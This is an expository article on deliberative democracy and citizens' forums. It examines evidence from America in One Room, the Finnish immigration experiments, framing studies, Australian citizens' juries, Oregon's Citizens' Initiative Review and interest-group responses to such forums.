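The effect also seems to depend on how divided people are to begin with. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that did not meet the test for extreme polarisation. The two parties' supporters already mostly agree on AI regulation, so it looks more like these 21 proposals than the other 26.

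### One proposal as a calculation

A change among participants is not necessarily an effect of deliberation, because news or a second attempt at the same survey can also change people's answers. Researchers therefore subtract the change in the control group:

effect on the gap = (participants' gap after − gap before) − (controls' gap after − gap before)

One of the immigration proposals was to reduce the number of refugees allowed to settle in the United States. Before the weekend, Republicans gave it an average score of 7.05 and Democrats 3.30, a gap of 3.75 points. Afterwards the averages were 4.72 and 2.39, so the gap among participants had shrunk by 1.42 points to 2.33.

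Fishkin and colleagues report very little change in the control group's views, so deliberation's estimated effect on this gap is close to the full 1.42 points. If the control group's gap had shrunk by, for example, 0.20 points, the estimate would have been 1.22.

The same subtraction works for affective polarisation. Participants rated each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

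| Rating of the other party | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Democrats | 19.5 | 32.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 | +13.8 |
| By Republicans | 20.2 | 34.6 | 19.5 | 19.1 | +14.9 |

People's ratings of their own party hardly changed. The improvement of 14 or 15 points in ratings of the other party is large compared with other attempts to reduce partisan dislike, but ratings in the low thirties are still unfavourable.

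People with the most extreme policy views warmed the most toward the other party. The ten Republicans who gave extreme answers to at least 16 of the polarised questions raised their average rating of Democrats from 5 to 29. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that such people may have had the least serious contact with the other side beforehand. Part of the increase may also reflect the low starting point, since a rating of 5 has almost no room to fall. Ten people is also a very small group.

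### Did the effects last?

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of both groups in July 2020, ten months after the Dallas weekend. It combines each person's answers to the 26 polarised questions into one score, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average fell from 4.14 before deliberation to 3.87 just afterwards, but had risen to 4.05 by July. Measured against the control group, deliberation no longer had a detectable effect on policy views. The participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had faded similarly.

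Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading matters little when a government wants advice, because it needs to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is a reasonable defence of mini-publics as advisory bodies, but it does not support the broader hope that deliberation could make citizens less partisan, since these participants returned to their usual news sources and social circles and to a bitter election campaign.

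In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 59.5 to 31.3 per cent, a lead of 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Deliberation probably doesn't explain most of this difference. Before they arrived in Dallas, participants were already more liberal than the control group by 0.33 points on the policy score, which is more than the 0.27 points they moved over the weekend. The share of people with no education beyond high school was also 11 percentage points higher in the control group.

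Adjusting for these differences produces much smaller estimates. Fishkin and colleagues calculate that the leftward shift during the weekend raised participants' chance of intending to vote for Biden by about two percentage points overall, and by five or six points among those with policy scores between 3 and 5, who began near the centre or slightly to its left. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor influenced both the shift and the vote, which is hard to guarantee. The researchers also modelled the control group's voting and used the model to predict the participants' votes. It worked well except for people in that same middle range, who favoured Biden more than it predicted. The weekend therefore seems likely to have had some effect on votes, but one far smaller than 24 points.

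The evidence of greater political engagement is firmer. Ten months later, participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group, and were more likely to say that their political opinions were worth listening to and to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress. Their policy views also predicted their votes better, which Fishkin and colleagues regard as a sign of more thoughtful voting. It may well be, but people who vote more in line with their policy views are not necessarily less polarised.

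### Later editions

Fishkin's group at Stanford has since repeated the exercise online. NORC's *America in One Room*, a summary of the series, reports that over 900 people discussed climate and energy in 2021 and that opinions converged much as they had in Dallas. Seventy per cent of participants said they were willing to use less electricity, but this is a stated intention that members of either party could express fairly easily.

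In 2023, 582 registered voters discussed changes to American democracy, including voter access, election administration and Supreme Court reform. *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, an announcement from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, describes many significant shifts towards agreement between the parties. The topic was a hard test because election rules affect which party wins.

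The later editions make it less likely that the Dallas convergence was a fluke, or that it depended on people meeting in person. Fishkin directs the laboratory that runs and evaluates these editions, so they are not fully independent replications.

### What happens in like-minded groups?

In Dallas, the groups were mixed and the organisers provided balanced materials and moderators, so researchers cannot tell from the results which of these mattered. To find out, they have to give like-minded groups the same materials and moderation.

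Grönlund, Herne and Setälä ran an experiment of this kind on immigration in Finland in 2012, which they reported in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (2013). They surveyed a random sample of adults around Turku and scored their attitudes using 14 questions. They left out people with middling views and invited those with permissive or restrictive views. They randomly assigned volunteers to a like-minded group, a mixed group with four people from each side, or a control group that only answered surveys.

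The 207 participants formed ten permissive groups, five restrictive groups and 11 mixed ones. All heard a short factual briefing and then talked for about four hours. A trained moderator read out rules about respecting other opinions and giving reasons for one's own.

People with restrictive views on immigration became more tolerant, even when everyone else in their group had also started out with restrictive views. Sunstein's theory implies that those groups should have become more hostile to immigration. Participants also learned about as much in like-minded groups as in mixed ones. The briefing and the rules apparently had some of the effects that Sunstein expected only opponents to have.

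A later Finnish experiment by Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) compared like-minded groups that talked freely with like-minded groups that had a facilitator and discussion rules. Opinions became more extreme only in the groups that talked freely. This fits both the Colorado and the Turku results, and it suggests that group polarisation is a real risk that organisers can usually control.

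A recent laboratory study, *Deliberation and Polarization*, goes further in questioning Sunstein's account. Its 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, in either like-minded or mixed groups. Some groups had to decide unanimously, and others adopted the median choice. Deliberation consistently moved the groups towards fairer splits, contrary to what group polarisation would predict. But most political disputes have no compromise as obvious as splitting money equally.

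### What else could explain the convergence?

The people who attend mini-publics may be unusually open to persuasion. In Turku, the researchers invited 183 people with restrictive views on immigration to the final event. The 97 who stayed away were significantly more hostile to it than the 86 who came. In Dallas, participants had to give up a long weekend, while the control group only had to answer surveys. Both groups gave similar answers when asked beforehand whether people who disagreed with them had good reasons, which counts against a large difference in open-mindedness. But neither experiment can measure how people who refuse to attend would respond to deliberation.

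Participants may also give answers that they think the organisers would like, even though the surveys were confidential and more than 90 per cent of those in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. In the survey by Fishkin and colleagues, the median rating of the event was close to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and people who enjoyed a weekend about listening to the other side may want to report that it worked. In Turku, the briefing left out contentious subjects such as crime and unemployment, and this omission may have hinted at the answers the researchers preferred. If participants were partly being polite, their answers would also have drifted back once they got home, so the fading of the Dallas effects is consistent with either explanation.

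It is also unclear how much the discussion itself contributes. Fishkin and colleagues cite two studies that tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately and found that people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. However, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) studied an Australian citizens' jury about a road through a rainforest and found that most of the change came while jurors were absorbing information, before the main discussions began. America in One Room had no group that received only the briefing, so it cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of information. If information alone is enough, organisers could send people a balanced leaflet, which would be much cheaper than flying 500 people to Dallas.

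The improvement in feelings may come more from friendly company than from weighing arguments. Erik Santoro and David Broockman (2022) arranged video calls between Democrats and Republicans who were strangers. Pairs who described their idea of a perfect day came to feel much warmer towards the other party, but most of the effect had gone three months later. Pairs who discussed their political disagreements showed no improvement. The Dallas participants spent several days with the same people, so they had time for both kinds of conversation.

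These doubts would not all bias the result in the same direction, and none of them explains the whole result. The comparison with the control group rules out news events and repeated surveys as the main cause. The Finnish experiment drew its control group from people who had also volunteered, so willingness to take part cannot explain the difference between its groups. Deliberation probably caused much of the short-term convergence in Dallas, at least among the kind of people who accept an invitation to take part.

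### Is convergence an improvement?

Less disagreement is not always better. If one party's supporters were right about a policy before they deliberated, moving towards the other side would make them wrong. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) also use the Turku experiment to argue against the habit of treating moderation as a success and polarisation as a warning sign. In the experiment, people whose views became more extreme did not differ from those whose views became more moderate in social background or in cognitive or emotional profile.

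The Dallas results also show why the party gap is a poor measure of the quality of deliberation. Support for the Trans-Pacific Partnership rose from 23 to 62 per cent among Republicans and from 66 to 88 per cent among Democrats, yet the gap between the parties' average scores barely narrowed. This shift was deliberation working well if the experts made a good case for the agreement, but a shared mistake if the briefing understated the costs to some workers.

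Sunstein points out that a good discussion needs a reasonable range of views, but organisers cannot decide which views are reasonable without first making some judgement about the issue. For taxes or refugee policy, they can at least include the main positions of the two parties. With an emerging risk, the parties may not have taken positions yet, and experts may disagree about what could go wrong. The organisers' choice of speakers then has more influence on where the group converges, and it may be years before anyone can check the result.

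Convergence is more clearly valuable when people oppose a policy mainly because the other party supports it. If that opposition weakens after they hear the arguments, they are probably relying less on party cues. The Dallas results are consistent with this but do not prove it, because the experiment did not vary what participants learned about the parties' positions.

### Why politicians' incentives stay the same

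The 523 people who deliberated in Dallas equal slightly more than one per House of Representatives district. Even if all of them had permanently changed their views, no member of Congress would have faced a noticeably different electorate. Party whips could still have punished members for voting against their party, and activists could still have backed primary challengers.

If 60,000 people vote in a party's primary for one House seat, 1,500 of them would have to switch from one candidate to another to change the margin between the two by five percentage points. That is nearly three times the number of people who went to Dallas. The change would also have to last until election day, and the Dallas participants' policy views had mostly reverted before their own election day.

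To involve far more people, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday called Deliberation Day, on which citizens would meet in small groups before a presidential election. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this would bring more moderate, persuadable voters into politics, so candidates would gain less from appealing only to their party's base. Holding the event shortly before the vote would also leave less time for its effects to fade.

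Part of this plan is now technically feasible. The Stanford group's online platform uses an automated moderator and has handled up to 1,000 people in 104 small groups. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin used a larger experiment and a follow-up at the midterm elections a year later to examine whether such discussions could produce more deliberative voters. Recruiting participants is likely to be harder than providing the software. A national programme would have to attract people who dislike politics or distrust the organisers, and the Turku experiment lost more than half of the immigration sceptics it invited, even though it offered a €90 gift certificate.

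## Does deliberation weaken the effect of interest-group campaigns on opinion?

An interest group can change people's opinion of a policy without changing their values, by getting them to think about one aspect of the policy and neglect the others. Political scientists call this framing. Deliberation should weaken its effect if it gets people to consider the neglected aspects. Experiments suggest that it does so when people hear competing arguments together, but there is much less evidence that it can undo a long or expensive campaign.

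### How a campaign can shift opinion without changing values

Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997) showed people one of two local news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one focused on free speech and the other on the risk of disorder. Viewers of the free-speech report were more willing to tolerate the rally, mainly because they gave public order less weight when judging the rally.

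Researchers often describe an opinion as a weighted sum:

opinion = (weight₁ × evaluation₁) + (weight₂ × evaluation₂) + …

Each evaluation is how good or bad the policy looks on one consideration, and each weight is how much that consideration counts. Suppose someone rates a new genetically modified crop +4 for its effect on harvests, −5 for its risk to wild plants and −2 for farmers' dependence on a single seed company. If the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, their opinion is the weighted sum, 1.2 − 2.5 − 0.4 = −1.7, so they oppose the crop.

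The seed company then runs advertisements about hunger, and the weights become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The person's opinion is now 3.2 − 0.5 − 0.2 = +2.5. They still believe the crop threatens wild plants, and still dislike that, but they now support the crop. An environmental group could move them back by talking only about wild plants.

When a campaign changes how much weight people give to each consideration, it distorts their opinions if they would reject the new weights after thinking about all the considerations. But a campaign may also draw attention to something important that people had overlooked. A mini-public gives people an opportunity to think about all the considerations and decide whether to keep the new weights.

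### Does conversation cancel the effect of framing?

James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested this in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read a news article about a proposed American law to restrict political donations. One version presented the law as a threat to free speech, and the other as a way to limit the power of special interests. Some participants gave their opinions straight away. Others first talked in small groups, whose members had either all read the same version or read different ones.

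Among participants who had no discussion, those who had read about special interests supported the law more than those who had read about free speech. This gap remained when people talked only with others who had read the same version, but disappeared in groups that included readers of both. Conversation therefore reduced the article's influence only when it exposed people to the other frame. When Druckman and Nelson questioned participants again about ten days later, the gap had also faded among those who had not discussed the article.

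That fading is only partly reassuring, because a campaign with enough money can repeat its message until the vote. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and Druckman found that opposing messages tended to balance out when people received them at the same time. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one. A forum in which both sides speak on the same day removes the advantage of speaking last.

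The researchers in the 2003 experiment could form mixed groups because they had shown the two frames to different people. Selecting participants by lottery cannot guarantee such a mix. If one side has bought most of the advertising in a region, most of the people selected may arrive with its frame in mind, and the competing arguments will have to come from the briefing and the witnesses.

### The Bloomfield Track

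The participants in these experiments had read a single article, whereas residents of Far North Queensland, Australia, had heard about the Bloomfield Track for well over a decade. The track is a rough road, about 30 kilometres long, through the Daintree rainforest. When a bulldozer cut it in the 1980s, protesters buried themselves up to their necks to try to stop the work.

Niemeyer and Blamey (2005), in *Deliberation in the Wilderness*, write that both sides relied on emotive symbols. The local and state governments, which wanted the road, said it would flush out drug traders and illegal migrants and help defend Australia from attack by sea. Their most durable argument was that the 700 to 900 people living at the road's northern end had a right of access. Environmental groups used pictures of bulldozers in pristine forest, but their most powerful claim was that soil washing off the road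 would damage coral reefs near the shore.

In 2000, 12 randomly selected residents of the region spent four days as a citizens' jury on the road's future. They visited the track and questioned technical experts and community representatives. Before and after the process, each juror ranked five options and sorted 42 statements on a scale from −4 (most disagree) to +4 (most agree). Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, report these average scores for four of the statements:

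| Statement, in brief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion from the track is permanently damaging the reefs | +1.40 | −0.80 |
| The track is important for quick access to remote areas | +0.50 | −0.67 |
| There is little point in closing the track now that it exists | +0.58 | −1.58 |
| World Heritage areas should have no development | +0.92 | +1.92 |

The jurors came to doubt the main claims of both campaigns. They decided that an existing inland route could also provide access, and they worried more about the housing and businesses that a better road might bring to the rainforest than about the reefs.

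Their choices changed more dramatically. Niemeyer and Dryzek published every juror's ranking, which gives the following totals (a rank of 1 is best):

| Option | First choices before | First choices after | Average rank before | Average rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal the road with bitumen | 2 | 0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Upgrade it to a gravel road | 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Stabilise the steep slopes | 4 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
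| Leave it as it is | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Close it and restore the forest | 2 | 7 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

Before the jury met, seven of the 12 ranked closure last. Afterwards nobody did, and seven ranked it first.

Niemeyer and Dryzek explain how the two campaigns could together have produced support for a road that neither the jurors' environmental values nor the evidence on access favoured. A better surface, which would reduce erosion, would satisfy someone who believed both that the road was harming the reefs and that the community needed it. This person might care a great deal about the rainforest and still support the upgrade, because the argument about reefs had drawn attention away from the other consequences of a better road.

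The comparison between jurors' reasons and choices supports this account. Across all pairs of jurors, the average correlation between their sortings of the statements rose only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.52, while the average correlation between their rankings of the options rose from 0.13 to 0.72. The jurors shared many concerns from the start but drew similar conclusions from them only after deliberating. *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation* (Niemeyer, 2011) concludes, mainly for this reason, that deliberation corrected a distortion by reconnecting people's choices with what they already cared about, rather than by giving them new values.

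Twelve people are too few to establish this, and the jury had no control group. Niemeyer and Dryzek also consider a simpler explanation, that the jurors had hardly thought about the road beforehand and any serious attention to it would have made them more consistent. They found some consistency before deliberation among jurors with similar outlooks, but little or none between jurors with different outlooks. This suggests that the jurors did have real but divided opinions, but the test splits the twelve jurors into even smaller groups.

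This jury's views changed mostly while members were taking in information, so balanced information may have done more than discussion to weaken the campaigns. A survey of jurors also cannot show whether the reefs were in danger, and if the witnesses were wrong about that, the jury gave up a correct belief for a mistaken one.

### The Fremantle Bridge

Niemeyer's other case involved a symbol but no comparable campaign. The traffic bridge at Fremantle, in Western Australia, dated from 1939 and was in poor condition. In 2006 the state's road department, Main Roads, invited residents to a one-day forum on six options, which ranged from repairing the bridge to building a new one while keeping some or all of the old one. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of participatory processes, 165 people attended.

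Niemeyer, Ayirtman and Hartz-Karp (2013), in *Understanding Deliberative Citizens*, analysed how some participants sorted 36 statements about the bridge before and after the forum. The number whose sorting closely matched a view centred on heritage fell from 13 to 8. The number matching a view centred on safety and efficiency rose from 26 to 34, and the number matching a third view, openness to changing the bridge after considering all the issues, rose from 5 to 9.

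Rankings of the options moved much less than in Queensland. The favourite before the forum was a new bridge with the old one kept for cyclists and pedestrians. Afterwards it was a visually striking new bridge with only a section of the old one preserved, but the difference between the two options' average ranks was not statistically significant. The only significant change was a fall in support for repairing and widening the existing bridge.

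Niemeyer and colleagues argue that heritage had been prominent because everyone could see the old bridge, while few had thought about the danger to boats passing underneath. Pictures of vessels trying to get through made that danger vivid. In the 2011 article, Niemeyer treats the early prominence of heritage as a "passive" distortion, in which a powerful symbol dominates without anyone manipulating the public.

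Participants may instead have replaced the public's framing with that of Main Roads, the road department. Main Roads had identified three problems with the bridge, all about safety or engineering, and developed the six options. According to Participedia, people who received information before the forum were more inclined to consider safety, perhaps because the material unintentionally emphasised it. The forum narrowed the difference between them and the other participants but did not remove it. The Fremantle results fit both this explanation and the possibility that participants recovered a neglected concern, so they add little to the evidence that deliberation frees people from framing.

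### The Deliberative Reason Index

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) turned the comparison of reasons with choices into a general measure, the Deliberative Reason Index. The index assumes that two people should agree about the policy to a similar extent as they agree about the considerations. A group that clearly disagrees about both can therefore score as high as a group that agrees about both.

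The calculation has four steps:

1. Each member sorts about 20 to 40 statements covering the relevant facts and values, and ranks a small number of policy options.
2. For every pair of members, the researchers calculate two correlations, one between their sortings of the statements and one between their rankings of the options.
3. They plot the pair as a point, with agreement on considerations on one axis and agreement on options on the other. A perfectly consistent pair lies on the diagonal line where the two are equal. The pair's inconsistency is its distance from this line, which is the difference between the two correlations divided by √2.
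4. They combine the distances of all the pairs that include a given person into a score for that person, and combine the personal scores into a score for the group. Higher scores mean greater consistency, and random answers produce a score near zero.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are discussing whether to license a new technology. Ana and Ben have similar concerns, but Ben has seen many advertisements for the technology and ranks the options much as Carla does. Only Ben's ranking changes during the discussion.

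| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options before | Distance before | Agreement on options after | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.00 |
| Ana and Carla | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.14 | −0.8 | 0.14 |
| Ben and Carla | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.6 | 0.14 |

Before the discussion, the distance for Ana and Ben is (0.8 + 0.6) ÷ √2 = 0.99. The average distance for the three pairs falls from 0.75 to 0.09, so the group's score rises sharply. Ana and Carla still disagree about almost everything, but their disagreement about the policy now reflects one about the considerations. The distances also show that Ben was the source of the earlier inconsistency, because both pairs that include Ben were far from the diagonal.

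Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums, all in Western countries, on subjects including climate change, energy, stored medical samples and genome editing. The score rose in 16 of them, and 11 of those increases were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Across all the forums, deliberation raised members' scores by an average of about 0.11, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The Bloomfield jury was an extreme case, with the largest increase, from −0.07 to 0.49. An Australian citizens' jury on genome editing, a closer parallel to today's emerging risks, rose from 0.34 to 0.47, while its control group's score barely changed.

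Group building at the start of a forum mattered most to the group's score. Niemeyer and colleagues graded it on five levels, from almost no introductions to exercises in which members wrote their own rules for the discussion and received mindfulness training. Each extra level was associated with an increase of about 0.08 in the score. Neither longer forums nor those with more influence over a decision scored higher, and on complex issues greater influence seemed to reduce the score. At one climate forum, strongly sceptical members behaved strategically when decision-makers were in the room, and left once they realised that their views would not prevail. The group's score then improved, so a forum can look more reasonable because dissenters have left.

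These comparisons between designs are much less certain than the overall increase. They are based on 16 forums that differed in many ways at once, and only two of the studies in the collection had a control group.

Two of the 19 forums consisted of stakeholders instead of ordinary citizens, and each had a matching citizens' forum on the same subject. On the storage of medical samples, the citizens' score rose from 0.21 to 0.50 while the stakeholders' fell from 0.33 to 0.27. On forest management, the citizens' score rose by 0.13 and the stakeholders' by 0.08. Niemeyer and colleagues treat this difference between citizens and stakeholders as very provisional. People who represent an organisation may have less freedom to follow the arguments, which could explain the difference, although the stakeholders on forests also started from a higher score.

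A group can score higher while still being influenced by a campaign. In the example, Ben could also have become consistent by keeping the advertised policy and adopting Carla's reasons for it. A company that convinced people of a complete set of beliefs along with its preferred policy would produce a high score. Niemeyer and colleagues consider a similar possibility, that members might unconsciously adopt a framework from the experts. They argue that this is unlikely where the speakers disagree with one another, and they found no sign of it in their data. Their defence therefore depends on a balanced programme of speakers, as the framing experiments would also suggest.

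### The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review

Most people who vote on a policy will never attend a mini-public. Oregon, where citizens can put proposed laws on the ballot by petition, has tried to pass the benefits on to them through its Citizens' Initiative Review. About 20 to 24 voters, selected at random to resemble the electorate, spend several days examining one ballot measure and questioning independent experts and the campaigns for and against it. They then write a one-page statement of their key findings and the best reasons on each side, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters before an election. The state legislature authorised a trial in 2010 and made the process permanent in 2011.

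In 2014 a panel reviewed Measure 92, an Oregon ballot measure that would have required labels on genetically modified food. Vested interests helped fund both sides of the campaign. Opponents spent more than $20 million, a record for an Oregon ballot measure at the time, and most of it came from seed and food companies such as Monsanto, DuPont Pioneer, PepsiCo and Coca-Cola. Supporters spent about $8 million, some of it from natural-products businesses that stood to gain from public suspicion of genetically modified food.

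The 20 panellists met for four days in August and split 11 to 9 against the measure. In their statement, the majority argued that the existing "organic" and "non-GMO" labels were a more reliable guide for shoppers who wanted to avoid genetically modified ingredients. The minority argued that labelling would give Oregonians more information and more control over what they bought. In November the measure lost by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million.

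A majority of the panel agreed with the side that spent more, but they may have done so because they found the companies' arguments better, not because of the spending. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2016 that the genetically modified foods on sale were no riskier to eat than conventional ones, so a person could be sceptical of labelling without being influenced by Monsanto. Other people wanted labels for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a right to know how companies produce their food, and the National Academies' finding does not refute those reasons.

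A panel's verdict is poor evidence that a campaign influenced it. Seven of the Bloomfield jury's 12 members ended up preferring closure, as the environmental campaigners did, but the jury had rejected the campaigners' best-known argument. To show that a campaign swayed a panel, a researcher would need evidence about the members' reasoning, for example that they repeated an advertised claim after hearing it disproved. An 11–9 vote is especially weak evidence, because one changed vote would have produced a tie.

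John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues ran an experiment during the 2010 election to study whether the statements helped voters to resist advertising. The review panel had voted 21 to 3 against a measure to impose longer minimum sentences on repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. About two-thirds of voters who had not seen the panel's statement supported the measure, compared with about 40 per cent of those the researchers asked to read it. The measure still passed with 57 per cent of the vote. Many voters had never heard of the review, and people in an experiment probably read a statement more carefully than people leafing through a pamphlet at home.

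The evidence on knowledge covers more elections. In a chapter of *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations*, edited by Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does (2023), Gastil and Knobloch report that people who read the statements generally knew more than control groups about 39 factual claims tested between 2010 and 2016. Kristinn Már and Gastil also found in 2020 that people learned from the statements even when the facts did not suit their political side. This is encouraging because misleading campaigns often depend on voters not knowing what a measure would do. But voters can learn the facts and still base their decision on what the advertisements emphasised most.

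No survey could show whether the statement decided the result on Measure 92. The measure would have passed if 419 of its opponents had voted the other way, which is about three voters in every 10,000. An effect that small is far too small to measure with a survey of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of around three percentage points. The statement could have changed the outcome, but so could almost anything else, including a few days of advertising.

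Neighbouring California and Washington offer a rough comparison. California rejected a similar labelling measure in 2012 by about three percentage points, and Washington did so in 2013 by about two. Opponents heavily outspent supporters in both states. Neither state held a citizens' review, so labelling could lose narrowly without one. Oregon's result was closer still, which might mean that its review weakened the opponents' campaign, but the differences between the states' electorates are more than enough to explain a gap of two or three points.

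The review's format can also fall short of its aims. A version of the review in Valsamoggia, Italy, where 16 people met for two days, was one of the three forums in which the Deliberative Reason Index fell. The drop was small, from 0.36 to 0.31, and could easily be due to chance. Still, an official statement from a panel carries some authority with voters whether or not its members reasoned well, and voters reading the pamphlet can't tell whether they did.

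## How do interest groups respond to citizens' forums, and can they capture them?

An organisation that expects a citizens' forum to go against it can send a good witness, press for a friendlier briefing, lobby the government that set up the forum, or stay away and call the result biased. The political scientist Carolyn Hendriks did much of the early research on how groups choose between these options. Her research began with an Australian citizens' jury that she helped to run. The drinks industry withdrew from it a week before the jury met.

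### The bottle deposit jury in New South Wales

Under container deposit legislation, people pay a small deposit when they buy a drink, and whoever returns the empty bottle or can gets the money. South Australia introduced a scheme in 1977. Environmental groups and local councils in New South Wales wanted one too, partly because councils were paying to collect the drinks companies' packaging. The companies argued that deposits would raise costs and divert glass and aluminium from kerbside recycling, which needed those materials to be viable. Members of the Beverage Industry Environment Council, which opposed deposits, accounted for 90 per cent of Australia's soft drink market and 96 per cent of its beer market.

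In late 2000 the state's environment minister, Bob Debus, commissioned an independent review from a research institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The review, led by Stuart White, received 77 written submissions. Of these, 67 favoured container deposits, and nine of the ten against came from industry (White 2001, *Independent Review of Container Deposit Legislation in New South Wales*). The team also ran a "televote", which polled 400 randomly selected residents by telephone, sent them a balanced briefing and polled them again. Support fell from 71 to 59 per cent. The research was to end with a citizens' jury of 16 people.

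Hendriks (2002), in *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups*, describes four meetings at which the organisers tried to agree the jury's materials with both sides. Groups on each side asked why anyone would consult people with no knowledge of the issue. They wanted more time for their own presentations and wanted the organisers to rule on which statements in the briefing were facts and which were value judgements.

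The companies called the jury biased and said it was pointless because their market surveys already measured public opinion. They expected jurors to find their arguments too complicated and to treat the companies as villains. They lobbied the premier and the environment minister, who continued to support the review.

By the last meeting, the groups had approved the jury's briefing and programme, and the only remaining dispute was over a televote question about refillable containers. Several key groups withdrew because of it. The organisers deleted the question and renewed their invitation to testify, but the groups did not reply. Hendriks regards the withdrawal as strategic. Her reading of their motives calls for some caution because she belonged to the team the companies were criticising, but a question the organisers were willing to drop does seem a weak reason to leave.

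After the companies withdrew, the organisers also stopped their opponents, environmental groups and councils, from presenting, because the jury would otherwise have heard only one side. They renamed the event a "citizens' forum" and invited officials from the New South Wales and South Australian environment agencies and an American academic, who spoke by telephone. White answered the members' other questions, giving the replies that each side would have given. This was awkward because White was also leading the cost-benefit study of the same proposal.

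The forum met in Sydney from 9 to 11 February 2001. The organisers had written to 2,000 households and received 143 positive replies. After several dropouts, 11 members finished. They unanimously recommended a deposit of 5 to 10 cents on all drink containers except those for plain milk, with a collection depot within five kilometres of every urban resident. They also wanted the industry to help design the scheme and wanted companies and consumers to share the cost. Several members were in business, and Hendriks notes that they took commercial concerns seriously even though no company had come to explain them.

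The members' unanimous support for deposits is surprising given the televote. If each of the 11 had independently had a 59 per cent chance of supporting deposits, the chance of unanimity would have been only about three in a thousand. The independent evaluator, Elaine McKay, found that most members already favoured deposits when they arrived, which partly explains the result. She also found that members with reservations accepted the majority's view once the report included their concerns as conditions. The missing industry witnesses may also have made a difference, but we cannot tell how much from the results.

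The companies' complaint of bias had some basis, because the forum considered only whether deposits would be better than the existing system. The economics blogger Winton Bates (2012) repeats a criticism by the consultancy Access Economics that the review should have asked how best to raise recycling rates. The forum would then have had to compare deposits with the alternatives, including the voluntary packaging agreement that the industry preferred.

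The Labor government decided not to introduce deposits. In 2015 a Liberal premier, Mike Baird, promised a scheme during an election campaign, despite pressure from the drinks industry, including a threat of attack advertising. The scheme began in 2017 with a 10-cent refund, and by March 2020 people had returned nearly five billion containers. UTS (2020), an account by the university that carried out the review, credits White's research with giving campaigners an answer to the industry's economic case. The university has an interest in saying this, and even its account credits the review as a whole rather than the verdict that 11 citizens had reached 16 years earlier.

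### When do groups cooperate, stay away or disrupt?

Leaving a forum can help an interest group, even one whose testimony would have been persuasive, because its absence can make the forum's recommendation less influential. Suppose a company thinks a jury has an 80 per cent chance of recommending an unwelcome law if the company testifies, and a 90 per cent chance if it does not. A recommendation that everyone accepts as fair would make the law 20 percentage points more likely to pass, but one that critics can call one-sided would add only five points. The jury would therefore raise the law's expected chance of passing by 16 points if the company testifies (0.8 × 20), but by only 4.5 points if it stays away (0.9 × 5).

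Hendriks argues that interest groups have power over citizens' forums because of how the forums are designed. Organisers rely on the groups to inform the members and to show outsiders that everyone had a fair hearing, but the groups get less in return than they are used to. In most policy disputes they negotiate directly with officials. In a citizens' forum they give a short talk, answer questions and leave, and people they regard as amateurs then decide what their evidence is worth.

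This loss affects interest groups differently. An environmental group with little access to ministers gains a new audience, while a company that already has access gains little and risks public embarrassment. This may explain why the businesses withdrew from the New South Wales jury while the environmental groups stayed.

Hendriks later compared that jury with three other forums. Her book, Hendriks (2011), in *The Politics of Public Deliberation*, sums up each case in a word or two:

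| Forum | Place and date | Hendriks's description of the deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury on container deposits | New South Wales, 2001 | Wasted |
| Consensus conference on gene technology in food | Australia, 1999 | Digested |
| Citizens' panels on consumer protection | Bavaria, 2001–2002 | Over-protected |
| Citizens' conference on genetic diagnostics | Dresden, 2001 | Tested |

In *When the forum meets interest politics*, Hendriks (2006) found that interest groups' responses across the four cases ranged from cooperative engagement to "disruptive disengagement". Groups were most likely to support a forum when the political situation gave them a practical reason to make their case in public. In 1999, for example, a company selling gene technology needed shoppers to trust a new kind of food, and a public hearing might help. The Australian drinks companies, by contrast, already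 had customers and only wanted the law to stay as it was.

Hendriks (2005), in *Participatory storylines and their influence on deliberative forums*, also found that important players were more likely to take part, and to endorse the result, when a forum fitted local ideas of public participation. In New South Wales, consultation had usually meant talks between the government and organised groups, so a citizens' jury looked like a way to bypass those groups.

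Organisers could give interest groups seats in the forum. Hendriks, John Dryzek and Christian Hunold examined this option using German cases in *Turning up the heat* (2007). They rated forums of lay citizens well on the quality of discussion but found that these forums could struggle to win outside acceptance and affect policy. Forums of stakeholders could have the same problems, so including interest groups does not reliably give a forum more influence on policy.

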